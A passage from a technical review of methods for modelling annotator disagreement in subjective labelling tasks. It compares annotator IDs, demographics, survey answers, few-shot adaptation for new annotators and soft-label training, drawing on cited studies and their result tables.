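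The table shows the average absolute error of their RoBERTa model. The last column is the error in predicting the variance of a comment's ratings.

| Input besides the comment | Individual ratings | Average rating | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| ID | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
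| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

Demographics and survey answers together reduced the error on individual ratings by 22%. Using annotator IDs gave worse predictions than using text alone, and adding IDs to the other inputs also made predictions worse.

A second part of the system predicts which group a comment targets, so that a platform can estimate how members of that group would rate it. Fleisig and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, for this prediction. On 100 hand-checked comments, it identified exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly the right ones for 81%. For annotators who belonged to the targeted group, the error on individual ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

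### What could explain the difference

The dataset didn't come with annotator IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person. An ID therefore added no information to the full description, which identified most people almost as well as a real annotator ID would have. The experiment shows that RoBERTa makes better use of this information as sentences than as a number, not that groups matter more than individuals.

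Other results also suggest that the model used the IDs badly. Written IDs lowered accuracy in Deng's experiments with BERT too, whereas trained vectors or tokens for annotators usually helped. On the same toxicity data, identity was very useful to jury learning, which could represent it. Fleisig and colleagues report that adding IDs to demographics reduced jury learning's error from 0.81 to 0.61, while their own model's error rose from 0.77 to 0.80.

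The jury learning result also makes a shortage of labels per person an unlikely explanation. Annotators in this dataset gave only about 20 labels each, and annotator identity still reduced the error by a quarter. Having few labels per person hurts models with a separate output layer for each annotator, but it may not hurt models that share what they learn across annotators.

Zhang and Çöltekin's results have a similar weakness. They argue that rich combinations of attributes reveal what single attributes miss. On toxicity, their model had an F1 of 64.5, against 54.3 for a model with a separate output layer per annotator. But separate layers represent identity poorly when people have so few labels. The model could also have recognised people by their combinations of attributes, since the reported annotator counts imply that about two thirds of the test annotators on toxicity, and all or all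 but one on hate speech, also appeared in training. Only a test on new people can detect such recognition. A control with shuffled profiles would not detect it if each person kept the same wrong profile throughout, because a wrong but unique profile also works as an ID.

Another possible explanation is that people differ from others mainly over texts that attack their own group, and a dataset of general toxicity has few of these for any one group. Orlikowski and colleagues expected larger gains on more closely matched content. This may be true in general, but it can't explain why researchers using the same dataset disagreed. In Fleisig's study, the error also fell less for annotators who belonged to the targeted group (18%) than it did overall (22%), though this may partly be because these groups had little training data.

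Attitudes are a more promising explanation. When Fleisig and colleagues tested single features, the most useful was whether a person thinks toxic comments are a problem, followed by race. A model with only these two features and the person's social media use had an error of 0.79, the same as with all the demographics. The model probably didn't achieve this by recognizing individual annotators, because many of them shared the same three features. Each combination had 31 annotators on average, with a standard deviation of 142, which implies that some combinations were very common and that the average annotator shared one with almost 700 others.

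It makes sense that attitudes would help, because asking people whether toxic comments are a problem comes close to asking how strictly they will rate. Their answers may therefore provide much the same information as a few of their labels. Xu and Jurgens cite related evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. The 2025 study by Orlikowski's group didn't include attitudes, so its negative result doesn't apply to them.

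However, the single-feature scores are not very reliable. Gender alone gave an error of 1.0, well above the 0.88 for text alone, although a useless feature should leave the error about the same. Sexual and gender minority status, social media use and views on technology gave three scores identical to those for gender, which suggests that these four models failed to train properly. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

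### New people and shuffled profiles in 2026

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, combined the two controls that most earlier work lacked. They randomly split a hate speech dataset of about 50,000 comments and 11,000 annotators 1,400 times. In each split, both the test comments and the test annotators were new to the model. For each split, they trained a classifier with and without demographics and compared the ROC AUC.

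Demographics helped most when annotators agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. They also helped more when the training set was larger and included more of the test annotators' combinations of attributes. With three labels (hateful, unclear and not hateful), the correlations between these factors and the gain from demographics were modest, ranging from −0.32 for disagreement in training to 0.26 for disagreement in the test. The correlation with test disagreement vanished without the "unclear" label, probably because most of the disagreement involved that label.

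On one favourable split, a model with demographics had an AUC of 66.0 (out of 100), compared with 64.7 for text alone and 64.5 with shuffled demographics. On an unfavourable split, the same type of model scored 92.3 both with and without demographics. Real attributes can therefore help predict the labels of people the model has never seen, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2025 results, but the benefit is small even under good conditions.

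Since attributes help mainly on contested texts, Cai and Zafarani built a model that uses them only when the text leaves it uncertain. It first computes text-only scores *z*, then adds a demographic correction *r*:

final scores = *z* + α*r*, with α = σ((*u* − τ)/*T*).

Here *u* is the entropy of the text-only prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ and *T* set where and how sharply the correction takes effect. On a yes-or-no question, a text-only prediction of 97% has a *u* of 0.19 and one of 60% has a *u* of 0.97, so demographics mostly affect predictions like the 60% one. The table gives the ROC AUC with two text encoders. POPQUORN is the offensiveness dataset with 262 annotators that the 2025 study also used.

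| Dataset | Test annotators | Encoder | Text only | Demographic tokens added to the text | Correction when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | New | RoBERTa | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| | New | BERTweet | 87.1 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| POPQUORN | Seen | RoBERTa | 71.7 | 71.5 | 73.7 |
| | Seen | BERTweet | 71.6 | 73.9 | 75.7 |

The correction helped on contested comments but could make predictions worse on unanimous ones. It improved AUC by 2 to 4 points on POPQUORN and by at most 0.3 on the hate speech data. Cai and Zafarani attribute the larger gains on POPQUORN to its many contested comments and small number of training texts. Part of the difference could also come from the model identifying individual annotators by their attributes, because the POPQUORN annotators had all been available for training, and Orlikowski's group had traced the benefit of attributes on the same data to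 people with unique profiles.

### From individuals to averages

Demographic attributes may be more useful for predicting averages than individual labels. Wang and colleagues trained four language models on three offensiveness and safety datasets, with and without the annotator's profile. In one version, the model also had to reason about how the profile might affect the annotator's reaction. The table averages the results over models and datasets.

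| Target | Score | Text only | Profile | Profile with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | F1 (higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.351 |
| Group's average label | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| All annotators' average label | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

They explain that averaging cancels individual quirks. When the target is the average of *n* people, quirks with a variance of σ² add an unavoidable σ²/*n* to the squared error. In the example with 55% and 45%, ignoring age adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the error. For one person, quirks add about 0.25, so knowing the person's age removes 1% of the error. For the average of 50 people in one age group, quirks add about 0.005, so knowing the group's age removes a third.

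The argument is sound, but it doesn't fully explain the table. These models always output their most probable answer, so a text-only model gives every annotator of a comment the same label, and its predicted average is 0 or 1. Adding profiles varies the input between annotators, which produces averages in between and can reduce squared error even if the model assigns the labels to the wrong people. Shuffling the profiles among a comment's annotators would leave the predicted average unchanged, so the improvement in the last row isn't evidence that the model matches labels to the right annotators.

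Other results from the study are better evidence of real knowledge about groups. When the models used reasoning, their predictions partly matched which groups tend to find texts more offensive. They were much worse at predicting how a group would react to a particular text. At this second task, only the models that Wang and colleagues prompted without training did significantly better than chance, and by less than 4 percentage points.

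Adding a demographic profile to the prompt can also make predictions worse for some groups. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested how closely the rating distributions of 23 language models matched those of different groups, using the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data from the 2025 study. Without a profile, the models matched white and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile tended to move predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest on offensiveness, where combining two attributes made the match with minority groups even worse.

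One of their examples is a Reddit comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated. Telling Llama 70B to answer as a man raised its match with the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91, but telling it to answer as a woman raised its match with the women's ratings only from 0.64 to 0.67. Two of the women chose "not offensive at all" and one chose "very offensive", but the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Occhipinti and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and found the uneven effect of profiles only in the tuned versions.

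## Annotators the model has never seen

Training changes an annotator's vector only through that person's labels. If someone joins the 819 annotators of MultiDomain Agreement after training, their vector still has its random initial values. In a model that adds this vector to the text's vector, such as AART, those values make the newcomer look arbitrarily strict or lenient. In a model that feeds the vector into the encoder, they can also distort how the encoder processes the text. This is why neither Deng and colleagues nor Orlikowski and colleagues gained anything from annotators' identities when they tested on new people.

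A developer therefore has to replace the untrained vector. The options depend on what the new annotator has provided, which may be nothing, a few attributes, answers to a short survey, or some labels.

### The average annotator

If nothing is known about the newcomer, the developer can use the average of all the trained vectors. *Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations* (2022) describes a model that does this at prediction time, using the average to represent an expert. Every newcomer then gets the same prediction for a text, as they would from a text-only model.

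Averaging the known annotators' vectors gives a different prediction from averaging their predictions. Suppose a summing model has two known annotators, whose scores for "offensive" on a tweet are −1 and 4. These correspond to probabilities of 27% and 98%, which average 63%. The average vector gives a score of 1.5, or 82%. For a newcomer who is equally likely to resemble either annotator, 63% is the right forecast. Averaging the predictions takes little extra computation unless the vector enters the encoder, in which case it requires one encoder run per known annotator.

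### Attributes and survey answers

Attributes let a model use group embeddings or compute a vector from a new annotator's profile, but so far they have barely improved predictions for new annotators. Survey answers seem more useful. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) compared attributes, survey answers and the annotator's ratings of other comments, using the same toxicity ratings and survey as Fleisig and colleagues.

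They wrote this information out as a text description and used it in two ways. First, they put it in a prompt for Mistral, a language model that had no training on these annotators. Second, they used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the description and the comment into a vector, and trained a small network to predict the rating from it. Mistral and the OpenAI model are both old now. The table shows the average absolute error.

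| Information besides the comment | Prompted Mistral | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Ratings of other comments | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Ratings and survey answers | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The Mistral column is better evidence about new annotators, because Mistral never trained on these people and so can't have learned to recognise them. A handful of survey answers helped Mistral as much as the person's other ratings did, though either one reduced the error by only 6%.

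The trained network gained more, but Jaggi and colleagues don't report whether its test annotators also appeared in training. About 91% of the labels were in the training set, so a random split would have put some of nearly every annotator's labels there. The network's error also rose from 0.66 to 0.69 when survey answers were added to the ratings, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise.

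They also tried a recommender-style model, which joins a trainable vector for each annotator to RoBERTa's text vector. Its lowest error was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for RoBERTa without the annotator vectors. A new annotator would again start with an untrained vector.

A survey doesn't fully avoid the privacy problem of collecting demographics. Jaggi and colleagues predicted gender from the survey answers correctly 63% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common gender.

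### Fitting a vector from a few labels

Once a newcomer has labelled some texts, the developer can freeze the encoder and the output layer and train only the new vector. In a summing model with yes-or-no labels, this means estimating one number, *b* = *w*·*e*, which is how much the newcomer's scores differ from the average annotator's. If *z* is the average annotator's score for a text, the newcomer's is *z* + *b*. The fit minimises

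cross-entropy + *b*²/(2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of *b* among the known annotators. Without the second term, a single "offensive" label would push *b* to infinity. With it, the best *b* satisfies

(number of "offensive" labels) − (number the model expects, given *b*) = *b*/σ².

This balances the labels against a penalty, as AART does, but the penalty is squared. Suppose the average annotator has a 30% chance of calling each of these tweets offensive, σ is 1, and the newcomer calls 60% of them offensive.

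| Labels given | "Offensive" labels | Estimated *b* | Predicted chance of "offensive" | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 6–75% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.69 | 46% | 19–76% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.89 | 51% | 27–75% |
| 20 | 12 | 1.04 | 55% | 35–73% |
| 50 | 30 | 1.16 | 58% | 44–70% |
| 100 | 60 | 1.20 | 59% | 49–68% |

Five labels move the prediction just over halfway from 30% to 60%, and twenty move it more than four fifths of the way. But even after twenty, the newcomer could plausibly be anywhere from slightly to much stricter than average. The first label raises the prediction to 43% if it is "offensive" but lowers it only to 25% if it isn't, because "offensive" is the more surprising answer.

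How quickly the estimate moves depends on how much the known annotators differ. The estimate depends on the number of labels multiplied by σ², so if σ were 0.5 instead of 1, twenty labels would move it only as far as five do here.

The estimate also moves more slowly in a more flexible model. If the model had separate numbers for jokes about Covid and jokes about nationalities, twenty labels split evenly would give ten for each, and both predictions would reach 51% instead of 55%. If all twenty labels were for Covid jokes, the prediction for nationality jokes would stay at 30%.

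Researchers who personalise chatbots face the same problem when they predict which of two replies a user will prefer. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a large set of parameters shared by all users and a small set for each person. *LoRe* (2025) represents a user's taste as a weighted mixture of a few shared scoring functions. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so a few of the user's choices can determine them fairly well, but the model can't accurately fit a new user whose taste no such mixture can represent. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that when the shared part stays fixed, fitting a user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which avoids the instability of training both parts together.

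### Which texts to ask about

Some labels give more information about a new annotator than others. In the summing model, a label's information about *b* is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of "offensive". This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%, so a label on a contested text gives about as much information as five labels on a clear one. The reward factorization method similarly queries users on the pair of replies for which the prediction is least certain, given what has been learned about their weights.

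Zhang and Çöltekin cite a 2021 experiment by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a model given a few of an annotator's labels on highly controversial texts beat a model without personal information. But people also contradict themselves most on contested texts, and the formula doesn't account for this.

In *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing the texts that new annotators label. They trained a model on some of the annotators, giving each a separate output layer, then trained it further on 16 to 128 labels from each newcomer without freezing the shared encoder. They used HS-Brexit and a new set of 2,000 Reddit posts that 24 students had labelled as moral or non-moral. With 128 labels per newcomer, F1 on HS-Brexit was 5 to 9 points higher than that of a baseline with a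 separate output layer for every annotator.

Choosing texts at random, or choosing equal numbers that the newcomer would call hateful and not hateful, worked better than choosing the texts on which the first annotators disagreed most. Random selection is more realistic than balanced selection, which requires knowing the newcomer's answers in advance. On average, annotators called 13% of the tweets in HS-Brexit hateful, so a newcomer would have to label about 500 tweets to supply 64 hateful ones.

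Training the model on other annotators first helps most when a new annotator has few labels. With 16 random labels per new annotator, it raised F1 by 23% on HS-Brexit and by 12% on the moral posts, compared with starting from an encoder not trained on the other annotators' labels.

### Matching a newcomer to someone known

A developer can look for a known annotator who labels like the new one instead of fitting a new vector. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, tried this on emotion in speech. They trained a model on podcast clips that 1,998 annotators had rated for how energetic and how positive the speakers sounded, and gave each annotator a separate output layer. For each new annotator, the researchers ran every layer on clips the person had already rated, chose the layer whose predictions best matched those ratings, and used it unchanged on new clips.

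The new annotators came from other datasets, so the recordings were also new to the model. The table gives the concordance correlation, which is 1 when predictions equal the ratings and falls when the predictions have the wrong order, average or spread. The table leaves out a third dataset that had only four annotators.

| Prediction for the newcomer | Energy, MSP-Improv | Energy, MuSE | Positivity, MSP-Improv | Positivity, MuSE |
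|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching known annotator | 0.415 | 0.367 | 0.329 | 0.458 |
| Average of all 1,998 predictions | 0.369 | 0.293 | 0.333 | 0.446 |
| Model trained on average ratings | 0.320 | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.391 |
| Random known annotator | 0.287 | 0.211 | 0.235 | 0.283 |

Matching clearly helped with energy but barely helped with positivity. Choosing a known annotator at random gave the worst results throughout, which supports using an average when nothing is known about a new annotator.

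Tavernor and Mower Provost tested 5 to 30 labels per newcomer and found that about 15 to 20 usually worked nearly as well as all the available labels. With fewer, many known annotators may fit equally well by chance. Five yes-or-no labels, for example, can form only 32 patterns, so 1,998 people would average about 62 per pattern, while fifteen labels can form 32,768 patterns. The matches were also fairly stable. Over 30 repetitions with different data splits and random seeds, a newcomer's match varied about as much as if it were drawn evenly from five to seven people.

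A single match can't represent a newcomer who falls between two known annotators. *CoPL* (2025) addresses this for chatbot preferences by averaging the vectors of several similar users, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences best fit the newcomer's answers. *L2CU* (2026) instead matches each newcomer to one of a few annotator profiles. Because it assumes that each item has a true label, these profiles describe patterns of error rather than differences of opinion.

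### Past labels in the prompt

A language model can use a newcomer's labels without any fitting if the prompt shows them as examples. Sorensen and Choi trained their system, Opt-ICL, to make better use of such examples. They started with Google's Gemma 3 12B and trained it in two rounds:

1. They used more than 40 datasets that involve human variation, randomness or uncertainty. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by a series of inputs and answers, and only errors on the answers count. The model therefore learns to use the earlier answers to predict the later ones.
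2. They repeated this on the competition dataset in question, with each sequence containing one annotator's labels.

Opt-ICL predicts a label from a prompt that gives the annotator's demographics and as many randomly chosen examples as fit into 3,000 tokens, followed by the new text. About 16 examples fit for irony, 29 for sarcasm, 35 for paraphrase and 29 for entailment. The next table shows how the error on individual labels changed when Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system. The scores are error rates for irony and entailment, and normalised distances for sarcasm and paraphrase.

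| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| One example instead of many | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Without the first round | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| Without the second round | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| Without either round | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
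| Always the most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

The examples mattered on every dataset, while demographics made a significant difference only on irony, where the effect was small. On paraphrase, the prompt also included the annotator's ID, and the model had trained on hundreds of labels from each of the four annotators. Its error still nearly doubled when the prompt contained the ID and only one example. The second round of training helped on irony and sarcasm, which have tens of thousands of training labels. Without either round, the model did worse on irony than always giving the most frequent label, even with the examples. Differences on paraphrase and entailment are less reliable because each has only 50 test texts.

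The DeMeVa team, Ignatev and colleagues, used existing language models without further training and put ten of the annotator's examples in each prompt. They compared two ways of choosing them. Stratified sampling keeps the proportions in which the person used each label. Similarity sampling looks for texts close to the new one but avoids near-duplicates, by repeatedly adding the example with the highest value of

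0.7 × (similarity to the new text) − 0.3 × (highest similarity to an example already chosen).

An example with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.29, so it ranks below a less similar but also less redundant example with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, which scores 0.36.

The choice of sampling method made little difference to individual predictions. With GPT-4o, similarity sampling had an error of 0.294 on irony and 0.175 on sarcasm, compared with 0.300 and 0.172 for stratified sampling. Adding the annotators' written explanations reduced GPT-4o's error by about 0.01 to 0.02 on paraphrase and entailment, but made Llama 3.1 70B slightly worse on entailment. Llama and Claude Haiku 3.5 did worse on irony than a baseline that always gives the most frequent label, which Ignatev and colleagues attribute to the models' poor support for some of the dataset's languages.

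The models were good at reproducing how annotators used a scale. One paraphrase annotator often chose 0, and the models often predicted 0 for that annotator but never for two others who rarely chose it. The models were worse at predicting disagreement on texts that look straightforward. In one exchange, someone recalls when a silver rupee was a day's pay, and another replies, "How old are you?" Most annotators found this ironic, but the models tended to predict unanimous answers on such texts.

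The competition included no unseen annotators. This matters more for Opt-ICL than for DeMeVa, because Opt-ICL's second round of training used other labels from the people in the test. DeMeVa's language models had no such training, so every annotator was new to them. But DeMeVa chose its ten examples from the person's whole labeling history, which averaged about 120 labels for irony. If a newcomer had only ten labels, it would have to use all of them.

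### How many labels a newcomer must give

He, Qi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples directly in *PERSONAJUDGE*. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could prefer either reply or stay neutral. Four language models, none trained on data from these people, then predicted each person's judgements. The models' accuracy was as follows.

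| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.511 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.519 |
| 8 | 0.503 | 0.519 |

One example was slightly worse than none, and the gains levelled off after four. The study also tested prompts with other people's examples, a control that the competition systems lacked. Accuracy with the person's own examples was 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness, so the models learned something about the individual. Spoken explanations of past judgements helped further. With eight explained examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.581 and 0.558, compared with 0.482 and 0.500 without any.

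Four labels may be enough for a prompt, but methods that change more of the model have used far more. Golazizian and colleagues report their main results with 128 labels per newcomer. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each annotator on hundreds of labels with explanations, and lists newcomers with only a few examples as an open problem. Lowmanstone and colleagues' null result on the number of labels doesn't cover complete newcomers, because every annotator in their study had at least one label in training.

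The early plateau in the prompting study may also have arisen because the examples didn't show how often each person stays neutral. Where possible, He and colleagues used equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral judgements. Averaged over all settings, their predictions were not significantly better than always giving each person's most frequent answer. But that baseline has an advantage over a model predicting for a real newcomer, because four labels often wouldn't reveal which of three answers a person uses most.

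## Predicting the spread of opinion

A moderation team may not need to know how any particular person would judge a tweet, only whether 10% or 50% of users would object to it. A model can make that forecast in two ways. The direct route is to train a text-only model on soft labels. The individual route is to predict each annotator's label and average the predictions:

p̄(*y* | *x*) = (1/*n*) Σ p(*y* | *x*, *a*).

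The sum can run over the *n* people who labelled the item, if the model's input includes their identities, or over every annotator in the training data.

### Separate labels and soft labels have the same loss

Suppose *n* annotators label an item and *n*ₖ of them choose label *k*, so the soft label is *q*ₖ = *n*ₖ/*n*. A text-only model has to give everyone the same probabilities *p*. If it trains on the separate labels, its total penalty for the item is

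Σₐ −ln *p*(*y*ₐ) = −Σₖ *n*ₖ ln *p*ₖ = *n* × (−Σₖ *q*ₖ ln *p*ₖ).

The expression in the last brackets is the cross-entropy between the soft label and the prediction. For the tweet about German tourists, the five penalties at a prediction of 0.6 add up to 3.37, which is five times the soft-label penalty of 0.673.

The two losses therefore differ only in the weight *n*. In MultiDomain Agreement every tweet has five labels, so the weight changes nothing. In the 2025 competition's irony corpus, an item with 21 labels counts about ten times as much as one with two.

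Apart from this weighting, training a text-only model on individual labels has no advantage over training it on their distribution. If a model of individual annotators predicts the spread better than an otherwise identical soft-label model, the improvement must come from information about who gave each label or from chance variation in training.

The training method can affect how well a model predicts the spread of opinion. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, proved that drawing one annotator's label at random for each item in each pass over the data has the same expected loss as training on the soft label (the share of annotators who chose each label). They then used small photographs of objects to compare soft-label training with a method that shows the network a different annotator's label in each pass. The table gives each method's cross-entropy with the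 annotators' label shares.

| Training labels | 5 per image | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| One annotator's label per pass | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 |

Separate labels did slightly better throughout, although the network had no information about who gave each label. A likely reason is that a changing label is harder to memorise than an inaccurate share repeated 200 times. When the researchers kept each randomly drawn label fixed for 50 passes, the cross-entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67. With only five runs per setting, none of the differences in the table remains significant after correction for repeated testing. Text encoders usually train for only a few passes, so the effect on text may be smaller.

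In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) tested 14 training methods on six datasets with six scores. Training on either separate labels or soft labels often worked best, which is broader evidence that the two perform similarly.

### What an even split can mean

A soft label of 50/50 can describe two firm camps or a population of waverers. Let *p*ₐ be the probability that annotator *a* would answer "offensive" if asked afresh, and *p̄* its average over annotators. The variance of a randomly chosen person's answer then has two parts:

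*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = mean of *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ) + variance of *p*ₐ.

The variance of a binary label is the sum of variation within people and variation between them. For an even split the total is always 0.25, but anywhere from none to all of it can come from variation between people.

| Population | Within people | Between people | Same person contradicts themselves | Two people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
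| Half always say yes, half always say no | 0 | 0.25 | 0% | 50% |
| Half say yes 80% of the time, half 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 32% | 50% |
| Everyone says yes 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The difference matters to a platform that lets users filter their own feeds, because a filter could satisfy both firm camps but could not help people who waver.

When half of a population labels an item positive, people may be split into two camps that each answer consistently, or each person may waver between the two answers. One label per person can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a model trained on soft labels. A model of individuals might, if it predicts probabilities near 0 for some people and near 1 for others. But a prediction near 50% isn't evidence that a person wavers, because the model may lack the information to tell which camp they belong to.

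Asking people to label the same items twice gives a direct estimate of how much of the variance is within people. The rate at which people contradict their own labels is twice the within-person variance, and the rate at which they disagree with others is twice the total variance, so the first rate divided by the second gives the within-person share. Abercrombie and colleagues found rates of 25.6% and 31.7% for offensiveness in tweets, which puts about four fifths of the variance within people. An annotator embedding could therefore explain at most about a fifth of the variation on such tweets, though the sample was small.

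Because annotators can waver, a model should average their predicted probabilities rather than their most likely answers. If five people each have a 55% chance of saying "offensive", the average probability is 55%, but a model that first picks each person's most likely answer would predict that all five will say "offensive".

### Five opinions are a small sample

If 70% of a population would call a tweet offensive, the share among *n* randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/*n*). With five annotators the standard error is 0.20, so an observed share of 0.4 or 1 would not be unusual. It falls to 0.10 with 20 annotators and 0.05 with 100.

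This noise does more harm in testing than in training. The observed shares are too high as often as they are too low, so the errors partly cancel when a model learns from thousands of similar texts. In a test, each forecast is compared with a single noisy share, so even a model that predicted the true 70% would appear wrong.

The number of annotators a dataset needs depends on its purpose. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* trained models on samples of the judgements in a textual entailment dataset that has 100 per item. About 10 annotators per item were enough for 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the models needed 20 to 50 to identify which items divide people. One reason may be that small samples can miss minority views. If 10% of people disagree with the rest, five annotators will all side with the majority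 59% of the time.

### Training on soft labels

Researchers first used soft labels mainly to improve predictions of a single label. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) gave their networks two outputs, one for the correct label and one for the soft label, and added the two losses. They tested this on part-of-speech tagging and on deciding whether a stem belongs to a word. With the best loss for each task, accuracy rose from 85.7 to 86.8 on tagging and from 73.6 to 77.1 on the stem task.

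The extra output might have helped only because the annotators' votes contained information that the correct labels lacked. To check, Fornaciari and colleagues replaced the correct labels in training with the majority of the same votes. The gain on stems was even larger, from 71.3 to 77.5, although F1 fell by a point. They think soft labels reduce overfitting by penalising mistakes less on ambiguous items. Both tasks mostly have right answers, though, and they did not measure how close the predicted distributions came to the annotators'.

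In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models predicted the spread of annotators' opinions on hate speech, abuse, irony and stance. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on soft labels alone and measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Soft labels gave the lowest divergence in all eight comparisons. On irony with BERT, it was 0.10, compared with 0.50 for an ensemble with a separate classifier per annotator and 0.55 for a model trained on majority labels.

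The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because some of the rival models had barely learned anything. On hate speech, the ensemble had an accuracy of 91.5 and a macro F1 of 47.8, the same scores a classifier would get by labelling every post acceptable. Its average confidence was about 95%. Such confident predictions of "acceptable" should be fairly close to the soft labels of most posts, so the reported divergence of 0.57 with BERT is hard to explain. Muscato and colleagues also excluded items without a majority label, which are among the items annotators disagreed on most.

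Both papers computed their soft labels with the softmax function, which doesn't preserve the annotators' shares. For a three-to-two split, softmax gives 73/27 if applied to the vote counts and 55/45 if applied to the shares, instead of 60/40. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly therefore still predicts the wrong share of annotators who object.

More recent studies suggest that soft labels improve predicted probabilities more reliably than they improve classification. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), soft labels markedly reduced cross-entropy with the share of annotators who chose each label but left F1 about the same. In image datasets, collecting new labels can change an image's majority label, so a model may improve just because its labels are newer. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026)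 separated this effect from that of soft labels and found that soft labels were more useful for calibration than for accuracy.

### Averaging over every known annotator

DisCo (short for "Distribution from Context") combines the two routes. Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023), in *Disagreement Matters*, designed it to take an item and an annotator's ID, turn each into a vector, join the vectors and pass them through two further layers. The network then makes three predictions:

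1. the label this annotator gives the item;
2. the soft label of the item;
3. how often this annotator uses each label over all items.

The last two help in training, because a single label in a sparse dataset gives little information about the item or the annotator. For a new item, DisCo predicts a label distribution for every annotator in its training data and averages them. Its input doesn't include who labelled the test item, so it predicts the opinion of the whole pool of annotators.

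Weerasooriya and colleagues compared an annotator-aware model with a text-only method that first groups items with similar soft labels. Each method had the lower Kullback–Leibler divergence on three of the six datasets. Modelling annotators therefore gave no consistent advantage in predicting the spread of labels when the input did not identify the annotators whose labels were used for scoring.

Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025) report in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* that DisCo did worse in the 2025 competition than the baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution. They then replaced each annotator's ID with a vector computed from a description of the annotator's demographics, and changed the text encoders and losses. The table gives the distance from the soft labels, where lower is better.

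| Dataset | DisCo as submitted | DisCo after the changes | Most frequent distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.45 | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Irony | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase | 3.71 | 2.21 | 3.23 |

Sawkar and colleagues attribute the gains to the demographic vectors and the new losses, but they changed several things at once. Their list of best settings includes the new loss only for paraphrase, so that loss can't explain the gains on sarcasm and irony. The revised model also recognised only 116 of 803 ironic replies, up from 92.

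### Distributions built from attributes

Parappan and Henao (2025), in *Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors*, average over annotators' attributes instead of their IDs. Their model predicts whether people would call a text unsafe in four steps:

1. The language model DeepSeek-R1 reads the text and describes two human values that could lead someone to call it safe, and two that could lead someone to call it unsafe.
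2. A sentence encoder turns the four descriptions into vectors and the model averages them. This average replaces the text's own vector.
3. The model joins it to a small trainable vector for each of the annotator's attributes, such as age, race or country.
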